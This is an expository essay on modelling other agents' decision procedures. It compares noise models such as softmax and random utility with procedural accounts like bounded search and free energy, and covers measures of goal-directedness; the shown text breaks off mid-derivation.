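# Modelling an Agent's Decision Procedure or Treating It as Noise

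## What it means to treat a decision procedure as noise

Agent modelling means building a model of another agent from what it does. Psychologists model people choosing between gambles, economists model commuters and shoppers, and computer scientists model game-playing programs, robots and software users. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys the computer-science branch and defines a model as a function that takes some part of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent. This definition is broad enough to cover the work in psychology and economics too.

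The observer is whoever builds the model, and the counterpart is the agent under study. The counterpart's policy is a rule or probability table that gives its action in each situation. Its decision procedure is the series of steps that takes it from its information and goals to an action. A chess program's policy is the move it makes in each position, and its decision procedure is the search that finds the move. A second program could make the same moves by looking them up in a giant table, so very different procedures can produce the same policy.

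Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the decision procedure as a function called a planner. The planner takes a reward function, which represents what the agent wants numerically, and outputs a policy. It contains everything rational or irrational about the agent. An observer can at best see the whole policy, but not the planner or the reward function.

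An observer may model a counterpart just to predict its next action, to infer its goals or beliefs, or to choose a good reply. A chess player who knows an opponent's weaknesses, for example, can do better than one who prepares for a perfect opponent. An observer may also use the counterpart's actions to learn about the world. Milch and Koller (2000), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, imagine American analysts who do not know whether an anthrax vaccine works but suspect that Iraq has tested it. If Iraq then buys anthrax to use against vaccinated troops, the purchase is evidence about the vaccine. The analysts can draw this inference only if they assume something about how Iraq decides, and Milch and Koller assume that it decides rationally.

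Real agents do not always choose the action that best serves their goals, and an observer's model has to account for this. A procedural model represents some of the steps that lead to the worse choice, such as a search that stops early. A noise model leaves out those steps and represents the agent as pursuing a goal with random error.

### The noise models

The simplest noise model is a constant error rate. The counterpart takes its best option, except that with probability ε it picks at random from all n options. The best option then comes up with probability 1 − ε + ε/n, and each of the others with probability ε/n. Computer scientists call this rule ε-greedy. Psychologists speak of a "tremble", and Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, describe the usual picture of it as a participant pressing the wrong key on a fixed percentage of trials, whatever the stimulus. Under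 this model, the counterpart is as likely to pick a disastrous option as one that is nearly the best.

Softmax choice ties the error to the stakes. If vᵢ is the value of option i to the counterpart, then

P(i) = exp(βvᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βvⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options. The number β, or inverse temperature, sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the best option takes all the probability. The same formula goes by the names of Boltzmann rationality and logit choice.

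The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the softmax rule in 1959 from an axiom about odds. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives a version of the axiom in which the odds of choosing a over b must stay the same whatever other options are available. If, in addition, no option ever has zero probability, the choice probabilities must have the softmax form.

Random utility is older still. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone, who was studying how people compare stimuli, proposed that a person's valuation wobbles from one occasion to the next and that the person picks whatever looks best at that moment:

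Uᵢ = vᵢ + eᵢ, and the counterpart takes the option with the largest Uᵢ.

Here eᵢ is a random error. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), the economist McFadden liked this construction because it is formally equivalent to a model in which an experimenter draws people at random from a population and each person has fixed tastes. The same formula describes a 70% share for option A whether one person chooses A 70% of the time or seventy out of a hundred people always choose it.

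### From Gumbel errors to softmax

Random utility models differ in the distribution they assume for the errors. Thurstone used the normal distribution. Softmax comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Its cumulative distribution function, the probability that an error falls below x, is exp(−exp(−βx)). McFadden calls this distribution "Weibull", which can confuse modern readers.

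First, suppose that the error on option i happens to equal x. Option i wins if every rival j has an error smaller than x + vᵢ − vⱼ. The errors are independent, so the probability of that is a product with one factor for each rival:

exp(−exp(−β(x + vᵢ − vⱼ))).

Second, x is itself random, so we multiply the product by the density of x, β exp(−βx) exp(−exp(−βx)), and integrate over all x.

Third, notice that the last factor of the density is just what the product would have contained for j = i. With that factor in place the whole product collapses into a single exponential:

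P(i) = ∫ β exp(−βx) exp(−S exp(−βx)) dx, with S = Σⱼ exp(β(vⱼ − vᵢ)).

Fourth, substituting t = exp(−βx) leaves the integral of exp(−St) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/S. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(βvᵢ) gives the softmax formula.

McFadden credits a simple proof of this kind to A. Marley, and adds the converse: if the errors are independent and identically distributed, they must be Gumbel for softmax to result. That makes the assumption rather specific, and no one seems to have chosen it because of evidence about minds. Modellers pick the Gumbel "essentially for reasons of analytical convenience", as *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) puts it. (Softmax has other defences, including one from an agent's limited resources for thinking.)

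Assuming that the errors are independent can lead to badly wrong predictions, as McFadden shows with an example. Suppose people choose a pony and a red bicycle equally often, and are then also offered a blue bicycle that is otherwise identical to the red one. We would expect half of them to still choose the pony and the other half to choose one of the bicycles. Softmax keeps the odds between the pony and the red bicycle at one to one, so it predicts that people will choose each option a third of the time. But someone who prefers the pony to the red bicycle almost certainly prefers it to the blue one too. The "errors" on the two bicycles are correlated because they reflect people's tastes.

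### Inference from choices

Softmax leads from values to choices, and Bayes' rule lets the observer go the other way. Let R be a candidate reward function and a₁ to aₙ the choices on record. If the choices are independent once R is given, then

P(R | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | R) × … × P(aₙ | R).

The first term on the right is the observer's prior belief in R, and the others come from the noise model.

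Suppose the observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the counterpart values A one unit above B or B one unit above A. With β at 0.85, the softmax probability of choosing A is 0.70 under the first hypothesis and 0.30 under the second. Each choice of A therefore multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each choice of B divides them by 7/3. After seven As and three Bs, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1.

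An observer who had assumed β = 3 would take the same ten choices as odds of more than 160,000 to 1, since a more reliable chooser reveals more with each choice. At β = 0 the choices would carry no information. The conclusion about goals therefore depends heavily on an assumption about competence. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that the probability of a policy given a reward function is undefined until the observer has a prior over planners, and softmax is one planner among many. Softmax assumes that mistakes average out, so an observer using it will conclude that a counterpart that keeps making the same mistake wants the result. Behaviour alone cannot show whether the counterpart's planner or its goals are responsible.

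### What the word "noise" covers

None of these formulas depends on where the error comes from, and researchers use one word for quite different things.

Some agents contain randomness. A program can draw a random number before it acts, and Sanborn and colleagues argue that the human brain similarly approximates probabilistic reasoning by sampling hypotheses at random. Such an agent may act differently when started twice from the same state.

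Sometimes a choice seems random only because the observer lacks information. Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* starts from the view that a choice is fully determined by factors, only some of which the researcher observes. The probability of a choice is then the probability that the unobserved factors take values that lead to it.

Sometimes an agent decides on one thing and does another. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the decision, an internal selection that the experimenter doesn't see, from the action that the experimenter records, and places an error process between the two. Someone who decides on A but presses the key for B has slipped, though their deliberation may have been sound.

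An observer may fail to predict a counterpart's choice because the observer lacks information or because the counterpart chooses by a random draw. Better information helps only with the first problem. To judge how far prediction could improve, the observer needs to know which problem is present, and cannot tell from the frequencies of choices.

### A coin and a clock

If a counterpart picks A over B in 70% of trials, then under softmax, β times the difference in value equals the log odds, ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The data determine this product but not β or the value difference separately. The counterpart would choose A equally often if A were better by 8.5 units and it chose sloppily (β = 0.1), or if A were better by only 0.085 units and it chose very carefully (β = 10). Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, notes that modellers commonly set the scale to 1 for this reason, but warns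 that the scale still exists even when the data cannot identify it. The data can identify ratios of value differences if β stays the same. For example, if the same counterpart picks C over B in about 84% of trials, then the difference in value between C and B is twice that between A and B.

The constant-error model also fits the 70%, with ε = 0.6. But if the difference in value doubles, softmax predicts about 84%, while ε-greedy still predicts 70%. On this test, people look more like softmax. In the studies that Sanborn and colleagues review, participants chose less consistently the closer two gambles were in expected value, and they reversed their choices on roughly a quarter of trials when the gambles were nearly equal. When one gamble was clearly at least as good as the other on every count, inconsistency fell to 2.39% in one experiment and 5.48% in another. Sanborn and colleagues consider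 these rates too low for response noise to explain all the variability. People may notice that one gamble dominates and stop calculating, which would itself be part of a decision procedure.

Two different machines could each produce the 70%. One tosses a weighted coin. The other contains no randomness. It reads the second hand of a clock and picks A during the first 42 seconds of each minute and B during the last 18. If the trials come at moments unrelated to the minute, both machines produce 70% As in no visible order, and an observer can't tell them apart from their choices, however many there are.

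An observer who always bets on A wins 70% of the time against either machine. Nobody can do better against the coin, but an observer who knows the clock machine's rule and can see the clock wins every time. Knowing the rule without seeing the clock doesn't help predict a single trial. An observer who sees the clock but doesn't know the rule might do better than 70% if they think to compare the choices with the times. Fitting a softmax model to the clock machine's choices yields a mild preference for A, but nothing in the machine corresponds to that preference.

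Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, ran a similar comparison on people. Students chose between two slot machines after watching four payouts. Each game was repeated several minutes later with identical payouts, without the students' knowledge. If the choice depends only on what is on the screen, it should be the same both times. If it is a coin toss with probability p, the two choices should differ in 2p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is 42% for a 70–30 coin. The 65 students in the main analysis fell between these two predictions. In Wang and Wilson's fitted model, the stimulus accounted for about 14% of the variability, with a wide interval of 5% to 29%.

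The other 86% can't be assumed to be random. The clock machine would give different answers just as often as the coin if the repeat came at a different second. Wang and Wilson make the same point about their students, whose choices might have depended on where they were looking or whether they were scratching their nose. Their figure for randomness is therefore an upper bound. Their simulations also suggest that the method underestimates the deterministic share.

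In the same experiment, students' choices grew more variable when they had six plays ahead of them instead of one. This could reflect either more noise or less weight on reward, because the two are mathematically equivalent in the model.

Noise models remain popular largely because they take little computation. The likelihood function of softmax with linear values has a single peak, so a computer can fit it efficiently. McFadden found in 1976 that models with normal errors correlated between options took a lot of computation with four or five options and were impractical with more, though simulation has since made them easier to compute. Procedural models can be harder still. Albrecht and Stone point out that learning another agent's behaviour as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, is NP-complete, so the known exact methods can take impossibly long as the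 automaton grows.

An observer who uses a procedural model must also commit to particular steps, which may be wrong. One who understands the clock machine in outline, but thinks it switches at 18 seconds instead of 42, predicts 60% of its choices and would do better by always guessing A. With the right rule, the observer knows when the counterpart will pick B and why, whereas the noise model gives only the rate. This is a reason to be suspicious of a high noise estimate. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* cautions that in psychiatric research, such an estimate can mean that the patient is following a simple heuristic that the researcher's model leaves out.

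## An agent whose search is cut short

Someone who wants the longest straw in a handful can measure every one, but with a barn full of straw it makes more sense to keep pulling out straws until one is long enough. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) uses a choice between straws to introduce agents that have far more options than they can examine. Its theory justifies softmax choice better than the convenience of Gumbel errors does, because it derives the formula from assumptions about the resources that searching requires. In this theory, β reflects how much searching the agent can do. If the theory is right, an observer loses little by ignoring the details of the search.

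The theory belongs to the study of bounded rationality, which concerns decisions made with limited time, memory or computing power. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people facing such limits "satisfice", settling for an option that is good enough. Ortega and colleagues review several ways later researchers developed his idea. The economist Ariel Rubinstein models the limits of the decision procedure explicitly. The computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein studies agents that weigh the value of a better decision against the computation needed to find it. Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, has looked for the program that scores highest on a particular machine.

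These approaches require an observer to model different things. Take a shopper who scans a shelf from left to right and buys the first acceptable jam. A procedural model in Rubinstein's style predicts that she may buy a different jar if the shop reverses the order of the jars. A softmax model that gives each jam a fixed value predicts no change, unless the observer thinks to add the jars' positions to the model.

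### The cost of thinking about thinking

It seems natural to describe a bounded agent as one that takes the effort of its own thinking into account. If U(π) is the value of a plan π and C(π) is the penalty for the effort of evaluating it, the agent should maximise U(π) − C(π).

Ortega and colleagues object that this only replaces one maximisation problem with another. Call the difference U′(π). The agent must now find the plan with the highest U′, which also takes computation, at some cost C′. If it subtracts C′ as well, it has a third problem to solve, and so on without end. Each new problem is typically harder than the last, so an agent with too little time to choose a plan is even less able to work out how long to spend choosing one.

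The regress is less of a problem in practice than it sounds. A chess player can take a second to decide whether a move deserves a minute's thought, without ever asking whether that second was well spent. Ortega and colleagues accept that agents can reason about their own thinking like this, but they claim that such reasoning can't define bounded rationality because it always leaves some of the computation uncounted. Russell's approach moves the problem to the programmer, who searches for the best program beforehand, so the agent just runs it.

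Their own solution is to assume that the agent does not know how much effort its search takes. The agent tries to maximise U until, at a point it could not foresee, it runs out of resources and has to act on the best plan it has. An observer who sees only the result could take it for a deliberate compromise between utility and effort, even though the agent never considered effort. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, claim more specifically that the interrupted planner appears from outside to optimise a quantity called free energy.

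Both papers acknowledge that one can always construct an objective that a given policy maximises, so an interrupted search is bound to look like the optimisation of something. Interruption alone doesn't show that this objective is free energy. For that, we also need an assumption about how costs grow.

### Free energy

Suppose an agent draws points at random until one lands in a target set. If each draw hits the target with probability p, it needs 1/p draws on average. Ortega and colleagues assume that the cost of this search depends continuously on p alone and rises as p falls. They also assume that costs add up over stages: narrowing the options to a tenth and then to a tenth of those costs the same as narrowing them to a hundredth in one go. Because the probabilities multiply while the costs add, the cost function f must satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Given the other two conditions, f must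 then be a logarithm:

f(p) = −(1/β) log p.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, support the same formula with an analogy from physics. A piston that squeezes a single gas molecule into a fraction p of its box, at constant temperature, does work proportional to −log p. They extend the idea to coins, doors and trains, each with its own amount of work per bit of information. In the more cautious view of *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), the mathematics carries over from physics but there is no literal temperature.

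The assumption about stages is the one I expect a sceptic to attack if they care about computing time. Under a logarithmic cost, going from 1,000 expected draws to 2,000 adds the same amount as going from one to two. If the cost were proportional to time, going from 1,000 to 2,000 would add a thousand times as much. Ortega and colleagues concede that nobody knows exactly how their information cost relates to a computation's time and memory.

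Now let Q(x) be the probability that the agent would choose x without deliberating, and P(x) the probability after deliberation. The free energy is

F[P] = Σₓ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, which measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its default. It is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Dividing by β converts it into units of utility, so a given divergence reduces the total less when β is high.

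To find the P that maximises F, define

P\*(x) = Q(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σₓ Q(x) exp(βU(x)).

Taking logarithms gives log Q(x) = log P\*(x) − βU(x) + log Z. When we substitute this into the free energy, the utilities cancel and leave

F[P] = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/P\*(x)).

Only the last sum depends on P. It is the divergence of P from P\*, so it reaches its minimum of zero when P equals P\*. The agent therefore does best by choosing each x with probability proportional to Q(x) exp(βU(x)). If Q is uniform, this is ordinary softmax.

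At β = 0 the agent sticks to its default, and as β grows without limit it always takes the best option. β can also be negative, which favours the worst options. Ortega and colleagues use negative values to represent a hostile environment that picks whatever hurts the agent most.

### The rejection sampler

An agent doesn't have to calculate any of this to choose with the right probabilities. Ortega and colleagues give a simple procedure, rejection sampling, that does it with random draws:

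1. Draw an option x from Q.
2. Accept it with probability exp(β(U(x) − U\*)), where U\* is the highest utility available.
3. If it fails, go back to the first step.

In any round, the probability that the agent draws and accepts x is proportional to Q(x) exp(βU(x)), so its final choices follow P\*.

Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and Q is uniform. At β = 2, the agent accepts A with probability 1 when it draws it, B with probability 0.37 and C with probability 0.14. It accepts about half of its draws, so it makes about two inspections on average.

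| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average utility | Average inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

Sampling has little benefit with three options, since the agent could look at each one once and be certain of finding the best. It saves effort when the set is large. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among one million policies. They squared evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and assigned the results to the policies at random as utilities. Q was uniform, and they ran the sampler 300 times at each value of β. The number of inspections grew roughly in proportion to β, while the gains in utility shrank.

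With the acceptance rule, the agent can find a good policy after inspecting only a few. At β = 10 it needs about 19 inspections on average and gets a utility of 0.89. At β = 20 it needs about 39 and gets 0.95. To be sure of choosing the best policy, the agent would have to evaluate all million. Adding another million wouldn't slow the sampler down, as long as the proportion of good policies stayed the same. The agent can also inspect many policies in parallel, because it can judge whether one is good enough without looking at the others.

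The agent needs to know U\* before it has found the option that provides it. If it sets U\* too high, it wastes effort, but an observer would see it choose with the same probabilities. In the three-option example at β = 5, an agent that sets U\* at 1.5 makes about 34 inspections instead of 2.8. If it sets U\* too low, the formula fails. With U\* at 0.5, the agent accepts A and B whenever it sees them, so it chooses them equally often even though A is twice as good.

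The draws also have to be independent. Ortega and colleagues first describe the sampler as drawing without replacement, which makes practically no difference with a million policies. With only three policies and β = 2, however, the agent would choose B about 18% of the time instead of 24%.

Other ways of cutting a search short produce choices that don't follow softmax. Suppose an agent makes exactly two random draws from A, B and C, possibly of the same option, and keeps the better one. It chooses A with probability 5/9, B with 3/9 and C with 1/9. If we remove C, the probabilities become 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. The odds of A over B rise from 5:3 to 3:1, whereas softmax with fixed values would keep them constant. An observer who saw enough choices from both menus could tell that this agent was not a softmax chooser. Whether interrupted deliberation looks like free-energy optimisation therefore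 depends on how the agent searches and what makes it stop.

### Different procedures, same formula

Several quite different accounts of decision-making arrive at the softmax formula, in addition to the random-utility account with Gumbel errors.

One is rational inattention, in which an agent doesn't know what its options are worth and incurs a penalty for acquiring information about them. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that an agent makes softmax choices if it acquires information optimally under a penalty based on entropy. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) describes this result as a foundation for softmax in optimal behaviour. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) identifies the penalty as mutual information, which measures how strongly the agent's choice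 depends on the state of the world and is zero if the agent picks the same option whatever the circumstances.

A rationally inattentive agent solves the problem of how much thinking to do, which is the kind of problem that Ortega and his co-authors believe an agent can't solve in full. An observer can't settle that disagreement by finding that softmax fits the agent's choices.

Ortega and Lee offer another interpretation, in which apparent noise could be the agent's precaution against sabotage. They prove that maximising free energy is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The adversary can reduce the agent's payoffs, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of the reductions. The adversary's best strategy leaves the agent indifferent between all its options.

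Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a procedure with more psychological detail, based on studies of how people move their eyes between products. The decision-maker starts with one option and compares it with a second. Noisy evidence about which is better accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The decision-maker then compares the winner with another option, and repeats this process until a deadline, when they choose whichever option is in the lead.

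The threshold turns out to be β. Without an initial bias, a beats b in a single comparison with probability

exp(βv(a)) / (exp(βv(a)) + exp(βv(b))),

where v is the value that drives the evidence. Over many comparisons, the lead must pass from a to b as often as it passes from b to a. If the decision-maker is as likely to consider b when a leads as the reverse, this happens only when the time that a spends in the lead, relative to b, is exp(β(v(a) − v(b))). That is the softmax ratio again.

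A real shopper may not have time for many comparisons, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues ran simulations with thresholds estimated from an earlier experiment on choices between snacks. They gave the procedure a menu of eight snacks, with 4 seconds to choose under high time pressure and 12 seconds under low pressure, and ran each case 10,000 times. The results were indistinguishable from softmax. Both deadlines leave time for about eleven comparisons, based on their bound for the average length of a comparison. This makes the procedure plausible, but they did not test it on people.

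The rejection sampler judges each option alone and stops when it accepts one, while the snack procedure compares options in pairs and stops when time runs out. An observer who had only the final choices could fit both with the same β and could not tell them apart. Eye movements might distinguish them, since the snack procedure often returns to options it has already considered.

This ignorance may not matter to someone who just wants to predict choices under the same conditions, but it matters more if the conditions change. A longer deadline allows more comparisons in the snack procedure, though β increases only if the threshold rises too. Extra time has no effect on the rejection sampler unless the agent becomes pickier. The observer can't tell from the fitted β which of these will happen.

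Choices at several deadlines reveal more. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider a version of softmax in which the probability of choosing a after t seconds is proportional to

exp(u(a)/λ(t) + α(a)).

Here u is the value, 1/λ(t) plays the role of β, and α is a bias that exists before any deliberation. They illustrate it with a choice between QR codes, where the decision-maker earns a euro for each black square. With no time to look, the choice depends on which code the decision-maker happens to notice. With some time, the decision-maker can check a few squares, and with unlimited time can count them all.

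Suppose someone picks code A over code B 60% of the time when they have to choose instantly, 80% of the time after 4 seconds and 90% after 12. The log odds are 0.41, 1.39 and 2.20. The first figure is pure bias, so deliberation has added 0.98 after 4 seconds and 1.79 after 12. An observer can conclude that β grew by a factor of about 1.8 between 4 and 12 seconds, but can't determine the absolute values of β or of the difference in u. Someone who saw only the choices made after 4 seconds would have mistaken the bias for preference.

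The model also predicts that if deliberation favours A over B more strongly than C over D at one deadline, it does so at every other deadline. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that this condition, together with Luce's axioms and continuity at each deadline, is equivalent to their formula. An observer can therefore test whether someone behaves like a softmax chooser over time without knowing anything about the mechanism.

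*Thermal Min-Max Games* (2026), which develops free-energy models for games, lists limited-depth reasoning, mistaken beliefs and explicit computational constraints as things that β and a divergence cost cannot capture by themselves. For example, a planner that looks only three moves ahead can fall into the same four-move trap every time, but a model with a lower β would wrongly predict a variety of mistakes.

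### Red buses and blue buses

The example of the pony and the two bicycles is also a problem for the free-energy model. In the best-known version, commuters split evenly between driving and taking a red bus, and then the bus company paints half its buses blue. If Q is uniform over the three options, the model predicts that the repainting will make a third of the drivers switch to the bus.

Bobu and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, raise this objection for robots that use people's movements to infer what they want. A person can reach around an obstacle along many nearly identical paths, and softmax gives a group of similar paths more probability simply because there are more of them. Their alternative gives a path less weight the more similar it is to the others.

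A defender of free energy can reply that Q should not have been uniform. If the default probability of the bus was 1/2, painting should divide it into 1/4 for red and 1/4 for blue, and the car should keep its 1/2. Ortega and colleagues prove more generally that dividing an option into any number of sub-options changes neither the choice probabilities nor the average number of inspections, as long as the sub-options' default probabilities add up to the original one and their utilities are consistent with its value. In the example with A, B and C at β = 2, adding an exact copy of B under a uniform Q lowers the probability of A from 0.67 to 0.53. If the two copies share B's original default probability, the probability of A stays at 0.67.

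The reply works, but only if Q changes with the menu. Suppose we fix Q at 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, and then withdraw the blue buses. The model now predicts that commuters will choose the car over the red bus by two to one, when in fact they split evenly. For any fixed Q, the odds between two options still don't depend on what else is on the menu, so Luce's axiom still holds and the original objection returns. To set Q correctly for each menu, something has to recognise that the two buses are the same for a commuter's purposes. That recognition is part of the decision procedure, and the model includes its result in Q without explaining how the agent reaches it.

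A flexible Q also makes the model hard to refute. The probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 could come from an agent that likes A best and has no default, or from one that is indifferent between the options and chooses A out of habit. For any set of utilities, some Q reproduces the same choices from a given menu. An observer who wants to learn about the agent's goals therefore needs separate evidence about Q, such as choices the agent makes with no time to think.

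### Free energy with several agents

Maximising free energy amounts to bringing P as close as possible to P\*, a distribution that gives more probability to the outcomes an agent prefers. Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Free-Energy Equilibria*, apply a similar idea to agents that interact with each other and see only part of their environment. Each agent has beliefs about how the future will unfold, and a deliberately biased probabilistic model represents what it would like to happen. The agent minimises a free energy that measures the divergence between the two. (The sign convention is the opposite of the one used by Ortega and his co-authors, who maximise.)

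Hyland and colleagues use solution concepts called free-energy equilibria, which allow agents to differ in how rational they are and to hold false beliefs about the world. To study cooperation, they compare these equilibria with what would happen if the agents minimised their free energy jointly.

The stag hunt, a standard game about trust, shows how far apart the two can be. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hunting stag pays 1 if both do it and 0 otherwise, while hare always pays 0.5. If each hunter follows softmax and expects the other to hunt stag with probability q, then

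P(stag) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(q − 0.5))).

In equilibrium both hunters' expectations are correct. Economists call this a logit equilibrium, and according to *Thermal Min-Max Games* it also results when players choose simultaneously and each incurs a divergence penalty.

At β = 2, the only equilibrium is for both hunters to choose stag half the time. If they instead chose their probabilities to maximise the sum of their free energies, as Ortega et al. define it, each would hunt stag about 94% of the time. At β = 5, there are three equilibria, in which the hunters choose stag about 14%, 50% or 86% of the time. An observer who knew the payoffs and β exactly would still need other evidence, such as the hunters' history, to predict which equilibrium they would reach.

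Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, report a similar gap between individuals and groups. In games with several Nash equilibria (outcomes where no player can gain by changing strategy alone), agents guided by their own expected free energy did not necessarily minimise the group's.

All this assumes that players reason about each other consistently, but people often don't. Evans (2021) relaxes this assumption in the Quantal Hierarchy model, which applies free energy recursively to a player's reasoning about others. One of its two parameters allows for imperfect choices, as β does, and the other allows for players whose beliefs about each other don't match. At its limits, the model approximates logit equilibrium, Nash equilibrium and "level-k" reasoning, in which a player thinks only a fixed number of steps ahead about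 what the others will do.

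## Scoring how far a system pursues a goal

Every model so far starts by giving the counterpart a goal. That is reasonable for a shopper or a stag hunter, but less obviously so for a thermostat or a neural network. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an observer should decide whether to treat a thing as having goals by which approach best predicts its behaviour. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts behaviour from the thing's make-up and the laws of physics. One who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples that go back to Dennett. We could suppose that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still need Newton's laws to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline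 case, since the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance is clearly better for the Go program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win at Go" takes one line, whereas a mechanical description of its policy network would be an enormous list of numbers.

The choice can also depend on the observer's field. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, gives the example of a slime mould that finds the shortest way through a maze to food. A control theorist can model the mould with feedback equations, while a developmental biologist finds it more useful to attribute goals to it.

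Dennett left the comparison informal. To quantify it, an observer has to say what a system with a goal would do, using a noise model to describe how often it would fail to do the best thing.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. If it is a device, a rule leads directly from its inputs to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and tries to achieve it. Each hypothesis covers many possible systems, so the observer averages over them. Let M_d be the average probability that the devices give to the recorded outputs, and M_g the average probability that the agents give to them, both weighted by the observer's priors. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then

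P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

To calculate M_g, the observer goes through these steps:

1. List the goals the system might have, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal, work out the best actions in every situation.
3. Assume that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions with probability ε. (This differs slightly from the usual ε-greedy rule, under which a random pick can land on the best action.)
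4. Average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, since the observer doesn't know how error-prone the system is.
5. Average over the goals.

The fourth step has a neat solution. If there are four possible actions and exactly one is best at each step, a record of T steps with k best actions has probability

(1/3)^(T−k) / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. Ten best actions in ten steps have probability 1/11. With one mistake, the figure falls to 1/330, which is still about 3,000 times the probability of the same record under random movement.

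Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis has four equally likely goals, one for each balloon. The device hypothesis lets the triangle react only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. These have 24 combinations, and the observer averages over every possible table of responses to them. The results below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better, and a difference of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the lower score.

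| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Switches from one balloon to another, if the agent has one fixed goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same, if the agent may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
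| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon still counts as an agent. It wasted a lot of moves, but a system that only reacts to the next cell would have had trouble reaching the balloon at all.

The agent hypothesis's score depends heavily on how errors are modelled. If the agent has one fixed goal, every move towards the other balloon counts as a mistake, and the agent hypothesis scores far below the device hypothesis. When Orseau and colleagues allow the agent to change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), the agent hypothesis scores 34 points higher than the device hypothesis on the same moves. Including goal changes in the model of the decision procedure explains moves that had looked like noise.

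The method gives a 92% probability that the random triangle is a device. This isn't very informative, because assigning each move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either hypothesis.

The result also depends on which goals and devices the observer considers, and Orseau and colleagues accept that agency is relative in this sense. In principle, the observer could include every computable device and goal, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. But some device would then contain an interpreter that could run any agent, so describing an agent as a device would add at most a fixed length to the description. The evidence for agency would therefore be limited, however much behaviour was observed. Penalising devices for computing time weakens this limit, but because agents' planning time is not penalised, everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues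 suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, for instance by counting their length twice, but the theory does not determine how heavy the penalty should be.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It leaves out the device hypothesis. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other.

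A mouse that wants cheese may be more or less good at getting it. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it with the most randomness, as measured by entropy. The idea is to assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single choice, this means finding the probabilities pᵢ that maximise

−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, subject to Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ = u and Σᵢ pᵢ = 1,

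where vᵢ is the value of action i and u is the average utility. With multipliers β and μ for the two constraints, the condition for a maximum is

−ln pᵢ − 1 + βvᵢ − μ = 0,

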